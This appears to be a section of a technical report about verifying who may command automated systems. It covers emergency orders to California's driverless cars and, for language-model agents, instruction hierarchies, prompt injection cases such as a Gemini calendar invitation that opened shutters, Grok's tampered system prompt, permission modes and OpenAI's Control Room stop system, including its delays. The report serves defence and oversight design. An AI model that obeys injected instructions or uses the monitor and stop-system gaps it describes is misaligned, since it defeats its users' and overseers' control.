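Buyers can most easily shift some of these costs to the maker before they sign a contract. Ruter plans stricter security requirements for future purchases, and a contract could make the maker pay for any equipment it disables without the owner's consent. Norwegian counties may still pay more for their buses if the new advice leaves them fewer makers to choose from. Norway's transport ministry says the extra cost is hard to estimate and has asked those consulted whether it would be reasonable given the benefit.

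## How can police and firefighters give orders to driverless cars?

A human driver stops when a police officer raises a hand and turns around when a firefighter says the street is closed. A driverless car needs another way to receive such orders, usually through its manufacturer's remote connection. Police and firefighters get their authority from their job and the emergency rather than from any tie to the car or its owner, so whoever receives an order has to decide quickly whether the person giving it really is an officer or firefighter.

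### Four routes in California

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers vehicles that operate with no human operator on board and requires manufacturers to give officials up to four ways of reaching them.

| Route | Who may use it | What it can achieve | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Emergency response officials | A remote operator immobilises the car, moves it as directed or lets the official move it | Operator answers within 30 seconds |
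| Voice link on the car | Officials near the car | The same | Official reaches an operator within 30 seconds |
| Override inside the car, if it has one | Police and firefighters | Someone at the car immobilises or moves it | None |
| Emergency geofencing message | Emergency response officials | The manufacturer directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area | Manufacturer issues the direction within two minutes |

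The statute's definition of an emergency response official "includes, but is not limited to" dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for testing these cars, in its *Order to Adopt*, count ambulance crews as first responders. Paramedics can therefore close a street to a whole fleet, although they have no statutory right to use the override inside a car.

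Officials may send a geofencing message by any "commonly available communication methods" and identify the place by its address, intersection or coordinates. A small fire department needs no special equipment, and a crew from another county can send messages the same way. This flexibility makes genuine officials less likely to be refused, but the manufacturer must work out whether each sender is one.

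### One message, from the fire captain to the car

A fire captain who finds a gas leak at a junction may want driverless cars to stay away for an hour. The manufacturer or the fire department could check identity at every step of giving that order.

1. Weeks earlier, the department notifies the manufacturer that it wants to send geofencing messages. The manufacturer has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. It could use that time to ring the department on a number it has found for itself, confirm who works there and issue credentials.
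2. On the day, the captain radios a dispatcher, who can check that this crew is at that junction.
3. The dispatcher sends the manufacturer the location and duration. The manufacturer can compare the sender with its registered contacts, ask for a code or call back.
4. The manufacturer's staff or software turn the message into a boundary on a map. They can look for other evidence of an emergency, such as fire engines on the cameras of cars nearby.
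5. The manufacturer sends the boundary to its cars. Each car can verify a signature, which proves that the manufacturer sent the command but not that a fire captain asked for it.
6. If the leak takes longer to fix, the dispatcher extends the closure. The manufacturer can check that the extension comes from the same department and concerns the same incident.

The two minutes begin when the manufacturer receives the message and end when it issues the direction. They don't include the time a car needs to drive out of the area.

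Registration is the best time for a thorough check, because officials are not yet dealing with an emergency such as a gas leak. However, the statute does not make clear whether a manufacturer may ignore a genuine official who has never registered. A firefighter from another county who comes to help with a large fire may well be unregistered.

### No required proof of identity

California requires none of these checks. The statute contains no procedure for verifying a sender. The DMV's testing rules repeat its provisions on the phone line, the override and geofencing messages with few changes and add no check on who is giving the order. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* justifies the changes to the geofencing provisions as aligning them with the statute, without mentioning forged messages.

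Manufacturers must describe their approach to cybersecurity in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV's definition of cybersecurity covers communications and remote assistance systems, so a careful manufacturer might explain in the safety case how it checks callers, though the rules don't specifically require this.

The rules are much stricter about the people who carry out the orders. A remote driver, who can steer and brake from a distance, needs an individual permit, a licence held for at least three years and a good driving record. A remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it, needs training and a valid licence. During a traffic stop, both must obey the police and must not move the car unless an officer directs them to. The rules on their duties don't explain how to verify that the voice directing them is an officer's.

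Manufacturers must include the emergency phone number in a published plan for first responders, so the number can't serve as a password. For cars with an override, the plan also explains how to immobilise and move them. Some commenters warned that publishing override instructions could lead to misuse. The California DMV limited the requirement to cars that have an override but kept the instructions in the plan. That is defensible, since a firefighter who has never seen the car may need them at the roadside, but knowing the procedure doesn't show that someone is authorised to use it.

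Someone who speaks through the car's voice link is beside the car, where the operator may be able to see a uniform or a fire engine. An impostor could wear a fake uniform, but wouldn't need one to deceive the operator by phone.

The override needs a lock that any police officer or firefighter who might reach the car can open. If they all carried the same key, responders would rarely be without one, but a thief with a copy could move any of the manufacturer's cars. Alternatively, the remote operator could unlock the override after looking through the car's cameras. That would be safer, but it wouldn't work if the car lost its connection, which is when a firefighter is most likely to need the override.

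### How the closure rule changed

The California DMV's first draft, the *Express Terms* published for comment in April 2025, was stricter about closures. It would have banned driverless cars from the area until the agency that issued the message allowed travel to resume.

After working with the police and fire departments, San Francisco's transport agency wrote to the DMV to object to having to clear every closure (SFMTA, 2025). It argued that this would take up dispatchers' and first responders' time without improving how the cars operated. Under the statute, the official sets a duration at the start and extends it if necessary, and otherwise the closure ends automatically. The agency pointed out that some emergencies restrict a road for days, while in others traffic can return before all the responders have left.

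The DMV adopted the statute's approach in its final text, which requires the manufacturer to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area for the stated duration or any extension. SFMTA welcomed the change in a later letter.

San Francisco's argument was about workload, but the change also limits the damage from a forged message. Under the draft, a false closure would have lasted until the supposed sender cleared it, and that agency might not have known the closure existed. A false closure now expires, but the statute sets no maximum duration, so a forger could ask for a week. Manufacturers could call the agency to check any unusually long request.

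The industry's main success was in narrowing the override requirement. Companies building vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals said they could not comply with a rule requiring that officials be able to drive them manually. Commenters also argued that equipment requirements belonged to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. The DMV agreed to require access to a manual override only in vehicles that have one. To move any other car, a firefighter needs the remote operator or a tow truck.

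The city had less success in asking for more reliable voice links. It wanted the links used by emergency officials to meet at least the same standards as those serving the car and its passengers. The final testing rules require a redundant network for monitoring the car's link, but they require only that the emergency phone line be available, free to public agencies and adequately staffed.

The DMV's public description of closures is stricter than the rule. According to its announcement, reposted by Sierra Daily News, driverless cars may not enter an area while it is closed. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes a DMV warning that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A manufacturer thus risks its permit if it rejects a genuine message, while section 38751 sets no penalty for obeying a false one. It therefore has good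 reason to obey any message that looks plausible.

### What has happened on the streets

The problems reported so far have involved officials who could not get a car moved, rather than impostors. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, describes a driverless car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it.

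In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 cars belonging to Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the city. Responders waited up to 53 minutes to reach companies. City officials said they got through to Waymo only after Mayor Daniel Lurie called personally, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Such a call may convince a company that the request is authorized, but few fire captains can arrange one. Waymo accepted responsibility for the communication gaps.

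Three days after the new law took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. The city had planned a geofence, but CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations after recent Waymo* reports that several robotaxis still stalled in traffic lanes. Some ran out of battery, and some took three to four hours to remove because the tow trucks were stuck in the same traffic. Because the geofence was planned, the event did not test the two-minute rule, but a car boxed in by traffic cannot leave an area however quickly its manufacturer tells it to.

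Four days later, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. San Francisco used another planned geofence during Fleet Week in October, closing part of the northern waterfront to robotaxis from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday through Sunday. Planned closures are easy to authenticate because the city and the companies have time to confirm them through their usual contacts.

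A second state law, SB 1246, will add to these duties from July 2028. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), manufacturers will have to acknowledge each geofencing message within two minutes, send technicians to the scene, and maintain enough communications capacity for their busiest periods. Cities can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for a vehicle that blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes.

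The acknowledgement could also expose forgeries if the manufacturer sent it to the contact it had on file for the agency. A dispatcher who received an acknowledgement for a closure that nobody had ordered would know something was wrong. If the manufacturer replied to the sender, the forger would get the acknowledgement instead.

*New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, says companies must enable emergency officials to shut down or move vehicles remotely. If this means officials can control a car directly, no remote operator will be there to question them, so the car or the manufacturer's software will have to check their credentials.

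A federal bill introduced in August would create a national process for emergency geofencing, though The Legal 500 doubts that the current Congress will act on it. Waymo told KQED, in *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*, that it supported efforts to standardise how companies deal with first responders. A shared directory of verified agencies would be useful in any such standard. If 1,000 agencies each had to register with five manufacturers, they would need 5,000 registrations. A shared directory would reduce that to 1,000, though one false entry could then deceive all five companies.

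### Traffic lights that obeyed any flash

Emergency vehicles have changed traffic lights for decades with a system called signal pre-emption. An emitter on a fire engine flashes at a set rate, a sensor at the junction detects the flashes, and the traffic signal gives the engine a green light. Early infrared systems used no identifying code, so anyone with an emitter that flashed at the right rate could trigger them.

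In the early 2000s, sellers offered copies of the emitters to the public online. In 2005 Congress made it a federal crime to sell an emitter to an unauthorised user, punishable by up to a year in prison. Unauthorised use carries up to six months. The law could deter sellers and drivers, but the sensors at junctions still could not distinguish a commuter's emitter from an ambulance's.

Later systems added a code identifying the vehicle. The equipment at a junction can reject codes not on its list and record which vehicle changed the lights. Before switching on this check, a city has to fit coded emitters to its own vehicles and collect the codes of neighbouring departments. If it misses a department, that department's fire engines will be unable to change the lights when they come to help. A fixed code can also be copied, so newer systems need the same protection against replay as a drone.

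A false request for a green light does limited harm because cross traffic still gets the normal yellow before the red. That probably helped cities tolerate uncoded systems for so long. A geofencing message can affect far more vehicles at once, but the vehicles' manufacturer has up to two minutes to examine it, while a traffic light must respond within seconds. Manufacturers could copy the coded systems for departments that send messages regularly and keep a slower route, with a call back, for everyone else.

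### Genuine police accounts, false emergencies

A list of approved senders doesn't stop a criminal who has broken into an approved sender's account. This has already happened with emergency data requests, which police send to technology and phone companies. US law allows a company to disclose customer information without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

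In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using compromised government email accounts to send fraudulent requests of this kind. Because the emails come from real government addresses, checking the address does not reveal the fraud. The FBI said the criminals exploit urgency to shorten the company's review. It advised companies to look for altered signatures and logos and to check that the legal codes cited fit the supposed sender.

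A company that doubts an emergency data request can decline it and wait for a court order. A car manufacturer that doubts a street closure has less freedom, because section 38751 gives it two minutes to act and no explicit right to refuse. But the manufacturer can cancel a false closure, while a company cannot take back a customer's address it has given to a stalker, so acting first and checking afterwards is more reasonable for a street closure than for a data request.

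The manufacturer would catch most messages sent from a stolen email account by calling the agency's dispatch centre on a number it already has. But the call takes time, and dispatchers may not answer during a large fire.

### Two minutes against a forged closure

The rule for deciding when a stop command needs a check also applies here. Suppose driverless cars would enter a typical emergency area of a few blocks 20 times an hour, and one car in 20 would get in the responders' way. If calling back to check each closure delayed it by two minutes, an average of 0.67 extra cars would enter. With 500 genuine closures a year, the delay would cause about 17 additional obstructions.

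A forged one-hour closure of the same area would divert about 20 cars. If each detour took ten minutes, the passengers would lose a little over three hours in total. Even 50 forgeries a year would waste about 170 hours of passengers' time, which seems less harmful than blocking 17 fire engines or ambulances. For small, short closures, a manufacturer should act immediately and call the agency afterwards. An automatic check of a registered sender's credential takes almost no time, so it is worth having in any case.

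The case for calling back to confirm a message is stronger if the message covers a whole city. If a forged message stopped 800 cars and each blocked a lane for half an hour, that would add up to 400 hours of blocked lanes, at a time the forger chose. Genuine city-wide closures should be rare, so calling back would seldom delay one. During the call, the manufacturer could stop sending cars on new trips into the area, which is easy to reverse, and wait for confirmation before ordering the cars already there to leave.

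The statute makes no exception for large areas, so the manufacturer would have to finish the call within two minutes or risk breaking the law. The DMV or the legislature could solve this by letting manufacturers wait for confirmation of closures above a certain size, as long as they have tried to reach the agency.

If a passenger is inside, an order to a single car can be more dangerous than a false road closure. A caller posing as a police officer might persuade the operator to send the car somewhere unsafe for the passenger. Stopping the car could also help someone on the pavement who is threatening the passenger. The operator should check the car's cameras before redirecting or stopping it, and should call the dispatch centre before moving an occupied car for a caller who is not visible on them.

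## How does a language-model agent know whose instructions count?

A remote operator who takes a call about a driverless car must decide whether the caller is really a police officer. A language-model agent faces a similar decision with almost every document it opens, because any email, web page or spreadsheet can contain text that looks like instructions.

A PLC has less trouble separating instructions from data because sensor readings and new programs reach it by separate routes, so a faulty sensor that reports the wrong level can't rewrite the program. A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and every document it reads as one sequence of text. The surrounding software inserts markers that show where each message starts and what kind of sender it came from, and a well-built application stops outsiders from adding their own. But nothing in the model strictly enforces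 the ranking of senders. Its developers train it on many examples until it usually gives priority to the higher-ranking sender.

"Usually" is much weaker than what a key provides. A drone that checks signatures accepts a random forgery about once in 281 trillion attempts. Suppose a model ignores 99% of the orders that strangers plant in its reading. If an attacker tries 100 different wordings and each has an independent 1% chance, at least one succeeds with probability

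1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

### Two published rankings

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers of language models, have each published a document describing whom their models should obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
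| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages it adds | Root rules |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model | The two levels above |
| User | The person using the product | The three levels above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec, such as avoiding swearing | Any of the above, even by implication |
| No authority | Web pages, attachments, quoted text, results from other software | Not applicable, unless a higher level lends them authority |

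The names can mislead. A deployer's system prompt usually belongs to OpenAI's "developer" level. OpenAI reserves the "system" level for itself.

Within one level of authority, a later instruction overrides an earlier one. People can therefore correct themselves, but they can't easily set a rule that holds if they later change their minds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by thezvi, discusses a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a cake, the model should check with them and order it if they confirm. The blogger would like users to be able to make such a rule harder to undo. A utility might want the same protection for a tank's maximum fill level.

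OpenAI has revised the document more than once since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. thezvi compared the new version with an older one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. In a new section, OpenAI asks the model to support people who try to oversee, correct or shut it down, and in a new note it tells the model not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden work. OpenAI also moved its rule on limiting side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The document describes what OpenAI wants, and according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully match it.

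Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, then operators (its word for deployers), then users. It describes the order as rough and not a strict hierarchy. For example, an operator can restrict what the model does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. The model should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email containing instructions, the model should take into account that the email contains them but not simply carry them out.

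Both documents have to deal with people who claim authority they do not have. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction's authority depends on the kind of message it arrives in, so a user who types "I am the developer" still has only a user's authority. Users also should not gain authority by claiming urgency, making threats or arguing cleverly about the rules.

Anthropic tells its model to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If text in a user's message claims to come from the operator, the model should generally give it only a user's level of trust. The model can be less wary if the text calls for more caution than usual, because it would follow that request from a user anyway. Similarly, anyone may press a machine's emergency stop, but only certain people may restart the machine. A stranger could abuse either rule, by stopping a machine needlessly or by planting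 requests for caution that make an agent refuse useful work.

Anthropic's guidance also covers agents that take instructions from other agents. If one agent says a manager has approved a payment that the agent itself has no authority to approve, the agent receiving the message should treat it as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself. It should check the report against other evidence before doing anything harmful or irreversible.

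### How reliably do models follow the ranking?

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, published by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI in April 2024, proposes that models rank instructions by their source. Models at the time often gave a stranger's text the same weight as the deployer's. The researchers generated examples in which a lower-ranking message either agreed with or contradicted a higher-ranking one, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the lower-ranking message when it agreed and ignore it when it didn't. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to prompts designed to defeat the model's safety rules improved by more than 30%, although the training had not included any. The trained model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

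Newer models do considerably better. In *IH-Challenge*, published in March 2026, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions of different rank while an automated attacker searched for cases it got wrong. Its average score on 16 tests of whether it respected the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of general ability.

A score of 94% is good for an assistant that drafts letters but poor for one that can open a valve. It may also overstate how safe the model is against a determined attacker, who can keep adjusting an attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 proposed defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

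### A calendar invitation that opened the shutters

Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. In August 2025 the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that it could control devices in a home. They sent a user of Google's Gemini assistant a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation, then switched off the lights, opened the window shutters and turned on the boiler, none of which the user had requested.

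The researchers had told Google about the problem in February. Google said it had seen no criminal use of the technique. It added defences, including asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions.

The shutters and the boiler worked correctly. Their commands came from the owner's assistant through the owner's account, so authentication and authorisation succeeded. The attacker had no account on any of the devices and needed only to send the owner an invitation, which almost anyone can do. A check at the boiler could not have revealed the fraud unless it included asking the owner to confirm the command.

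People often want an agent to follow instructions in something it reads, such as a recipe, a repair manual or a colleague's list of corrections. An agent that ignored all such instructions would wrongly refuse many requests. OpenAI therefore asks its models to use judgment. They should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow low-risk ones that the user clearly wants followed, and ask first when the user might want an instruction followed but it could do serious harm.

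In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. Somebody has tampered with the page, which now says to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The model should stop and ask. The user did authorize the model to follow the page, but this also gave authority to everyone who can edit the wiki, so a company that lists who can change its security settings should include them.

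### Instruction files and remembered approvals

Many agents read a file of instructions at the start of every job. Programmers often keep one called AGENTS.md beside their code, with notes on how to test and format that code. OpenAI expects its models to follow such a file when a user asks for programming work, and to give it more weight than a stray text file in a downloads folder.

The instruction file has much the same role as a PLC's project file. An email with injected instructions might affect one conversation, but a changed instruction file affects every later job until somebody notices, and it has the authority the user chose to give the file. An agent's long-term memory can have the same effect if the agent saves something from a web page and later treats it as the user's own preference.

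The protections recommended for project files also work well for an agent's instruction file. A company can keep a known good copy, require a second person to review each change, and compare the current file with the copy before important work. The agent should not be able to edit the file without approval, because a single successful injection could then permanently change its instructions. These measures take little effort for a file that changes a few times a month. They are harder to apply to an agent's memory, which may change several times a day, so the software should at least show users what the agent has saved and where each item came from.

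Remembered approvals need similar care. When an agent asks for permission to run a command, the user can often choose "always allow". Like a PLC's key switch left in remote, that setting shows only that someone once agreed. If an engineer permanently allows an agent to send files to a supplier because the first file is a harmless parts list, the same approval might later cover the pumping station's project file.

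According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the new Model Spec covers one such case, in which a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring bills of less than $5,000 without asking. The model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. This is sensible because the user approved paying a particular supplier, not whoever owns the account on the latest bill. But this protection works only if the model detects the problem. If the payment software stored the approved account number with the approval, it could reject any other account whether or not the model detected the problem.

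### Grok obeyed the wrong prompt correctly

An agent can rank its instructions correctly and still do the wrong thing if someone changes the highest-ranking text that the deployer controls. This happened twice in 2025 to xAI's chatbot, Grok.

In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change had broken its policies and circumvented its review process.

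xAI then announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could examine every change.
- It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Both incidents were failures in the process for changing the deployer's system prompt, similar to letting one engineer load a PLC program without the supervisor's approval. Better training in whom to obey would not have prevented them, because a model is supposed to follow that prompt.

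The second measure is the most important of the three, but only if software enforces it. xAI already had a review process in May, and somebody bypassed it. The system that delivers the prompt to Grok should reject any version without a recorded approval from a second person. Publication helps outsiders catch a bad change afterwards, if the published text is the text Grok receives. The monitoring team can shorten the time a bad prompt stays in use.

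### Asking a person each time

Deployers can also put checks outside the model, where no wording can override them. The simplest is to have a person approve each action. Many programming agents offer a choice of permission modes. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, has a mode in which the agent can only read and plan, one in which it asks before it changes files or runs commands, one in which it edits files without asking, and one that skips permission checks altogether. As with a PLC, switching the mode changes what the agent can do next without changing its instructions, so the agent should not be able to switch modes on its own.

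Asking a person for approval works well for rare and important actions, but people stop reading the requests when they are frequent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those actions were probably harmless, which makes it easy to approve a dangerous one out of habit. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer sees 50 a day, a dangerous one appears about once every 20 working days, after roughly a thousand that should be approved. Hospital staff in Norway reacted in much the same way to a warning they saw every day.

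OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could teach users to approve everything. It recommends that the user and the model agree in advance on a scope for the whole task. For example, before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000, a deadline of 24 hours, and the bookings it will make. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. Every scope must also have a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any other agents the model recruits must work under the same limits.

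The user makes one thoughtful decision instead of perhaps a dozen careless ones, but has to foresee what the task will need. If the budget is too small, the agent will stop halfway, possibly after booking a flight but not a hotel.

Another option is to let software approve routine requests. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second model examines Claude Code's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The mode is safer than turning the checks off, but probably less safe than reading each request carefully.

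### Credentials that cannot do the damage

An agent cannot misuse a permission it does not have. If a utility uses an agent to summarise a pumping station's alarms and gives its account read-only access, even a persuasive email cannot make it change a setpoint. When the agent does need to change something, the utility can issue a credential that covers one station and expires in an hour.

OpenAI suggests recording the agreed scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. For the London trip, a payment card with a $4,000 limit would cap spending even if the model disregarded the $4,000 budget written in the conversation.

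Limited credentials cause false refusals when a job is larger than expected. They also give little protection to an agent that needs broad access, such as a personal assistant that reads all of someone's email and can also send it. An injected order could make the assistant forward private messages using only permissions it legitimately needs.

### Separating orders from data

CaMeL, a design published in March 2025 by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, restores some of the separation a PLC has between its program and its sensor readings. It uses two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find the contractor's latest email and add the date of the next visit to the station's calendar.

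1. The first model reads only the engineer's request. It writes a short program: find the email, extract a date, create a calendar entry.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the date. It has no access to any tools, so it cannot act on anything else the email says.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
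4. Before each action, the interpreter checks that record against security rules. One rule might forbid sending anything from the project file to an outside address.

An order in the email to stop the pump has no effect, because the program has no step that stops the pump and the model that wrote the program never saw the email. This protection comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on how reliably either model ignores such orders.

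On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes email, banking and travel bookings, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also passes nearly three times as much text through the models, which makes it slower and more expensive.

The design does not suit some tasks. If the engineer says "do whatever the contractor's email asks", the first model cannot write a program without knowing the email's contents. CaMeL also does not stop a false email from supplying a false date, just as a PLC's design does not stop a broken sensor from reporting the wrong level. Somebody also has to write the security rules. If the rules are too strict, the user will keep getting approval requests and will tire of reading them.

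Losing seven tasks in 100 seems acceptable for an agent with access to pumps or bank accounts. A company whose agent can only summarise public web pages may prefer the faster system.

### A gatekeeper for robots

CaMeL mainly checks an agent's actions before they happen. A robot's actions also need checking after they start, because a movement that was safe when it began can become dangerous when someone walks into the room. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, April 2026) tested a separate layer of software between an agent and the robot it controls.

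The agent can only propose an action. Each of the robot's skills, such as grasping an object, has a description of the permissions it needs, its risk level and how to reverse it. The layer checks the proposal against its rules, then allows it, modifies it, refuses it or refers it to a person. For example, it might allow a grasp but reduce the force because people are nearby. While the robot moves, the layer monitors for violations and can pause the robot, return it to a safe position or hand control to a person.

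The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each method on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. In half the trials the agent attempted something unauthorised. In the rest, the simulation introduced a problem during the movement, such as too much force or a person coming too close. They also tested recovery from failures such as a dropped grasp. Two of the comparison methods imitated earlier robot safety systems that check a plan only before it starts.

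| Result | No checks | Checks before the action only | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during the action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Cases in which unsafe action continued | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
| Successful recoveries from failure | 33.4% | 32.0–38.3% | 90.7% |

A simpler set of fixed rules blocked only 59.5% of unauthorised actions, because it missed actions that depended on the situation, such as entering a forbidden zone. The full layer's checks before an action took less than a millionth of a second on average, so leaving them out would save almost no time.

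The study's design partly produced the large advantage that the table shows for continuous monitoring. The methods that check only beforehand could not detect a later problem, so they were bound to score zero. The monitor detected each violation with a probability that the researchers had chosen, from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the environment and averaging 0.6. Its detection rate of 61.3% is therefore little evidence of what a real sensor would catch.

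The layer refused no legitimate actions. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's unusually clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and they expect false refusals in real use.

The most worrying result is that the monitor detected only 24.8% of the cases in which someone came too close, mainly because it was designed to look for people in only one of the robot's four settings, "human-shared". The setting is a mode that determines both the rules the robot follows and the dangers it looks for. Someone who left the robot in a laboratory setting after moving it to a busy corridor would weaken its protection without changing the agent's instructions. The robot could instead watch for people in every setting and let an authorised person turn this off for a limited time.

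The study also tested a gate that requires a person to approve risky requests. The layer blocked every unapproved risky request with the gate on and let every one through with it off. The simulation generated approvals at random, so the test shows that the gate blocks unapproved requests, but not whether a tired supervisor would reject the requests that should be rejected.

### Stopping a model at OpenAI

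Somebody has to be able to stop the agent when every other check has failed. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for stopping agents across its research computers, where it trains and tests unreleased models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. On 18 November the company included the system in a wider account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

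*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system in which each research job gets a unique number from Control Room when it starts. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must also be linked to an approved safety case. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends its number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, Control Room marks the number as terminated and denies every later request.

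The 35-second delay comes from a cache that stores recent answers for a short time. Without it, Control Room would have to answer an enormous number of requests. With it, a job may continue on an old approval until that approval expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

The check does not depend on the agent's cooperation or on the researcher's code, which changes often and might contain mistakes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the rest of the job may keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. Anything the agent has already started, such as a long file transfer, would need a separate stop.

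If Control Room fails, the models stop as well. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already covered research on the most advanced models and would soon cover the rest. The rule prevents an attacker from keeping a model running by disabling Control Room, but it also means that one fault could halt all of OpenAI's research models at once, as a radio failure halted Germany's trains. This is reasonable for research, which can usually wait, but would be harder to defend for a model helping to run a hospital. OpenAI's public products do not rely on Control Room and have their own systems for taking a model down.

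### Who can give the order?

A researcher or a monitoring system can tell Control Room to stop a job, according to CIOL. The monitor is a model that watches the training of every frontier model and can order a stop when it finds a problem, The Insider reports. Under the safeguards described on 18 November, monitoring also halts a job automatically if the model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

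Other alerts about suspicious activity go first to an automated investigator that can page staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the teams responsible cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore run for half an hour after the first alert, long enough for a model to send thousands of commands, and then for up to 35 seconds more.

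OpenAI could shorten the wait by stopping the job before investigating, much as a Polish train stops when it receives a radio-stop. If 20 false alerts a week each caused a half-hour pause, the company would lose ten hours of work on individual jobs, which seems a small loss compared with the harm one uncontrolled agent could do. With 2,000 false alerts a week, it would lose 1,000 hours, and researchers might start looking for ways around the monitor. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published the number of false alerts or said how often it has used Control Room.

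The public accounts also give little detail about what each person may do. Raj does not report whether researchers can stop only their own jobs or anyone's, whether a stop that affects many jobs needs a second person, or who can let a stopped job resume. The last question is probably the most important. A mistaken stop wastes some research time, but a researcher with a deadline has a strong reason to call an alert false, so someone outside the project should approve the restart.

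People outside the company may eventually be able to order a shutdown too. According to the consultant Goryachev (2026), a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require powerful AI systems to have a means of shutdown, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use after certain incidents. If it becomes law, AI companies will need a reliable way to tell whether an order really came from the secretary's office. Otherwise they would have the same problem as a car manufacturer that has two minutes to decide whether a message really came from a fire captain.

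## What must makers and operators be able to show?

Outsiders can rarely tell how well a company checks who may change or stop its controllers. They depend on what the company publishes, unless a law requires evidence or a buyer insists on a test. The European Union will soon require manufacturers to build machines that produce some of that evidence, while American water utilities still decide most of these matters for themselves.

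### The EU's rules for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) covers most new machines with moving parts, including pumps, industrial robots and driverless warehouse vehicles. Trains, aircraft and ordinary road vehicles fall under other laws. A maker must meet the safety requirements in Annex III before selling a machine, and several of these requirements concern instructions and modes.

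| Subject | What the maker has to ensure |
|---|---|
| Choice of mode | The selected mode overrides all others except the emergency stop. If modes need different protective measures, the selector locks in each position, or another method restricts functions to certain categories of operator |
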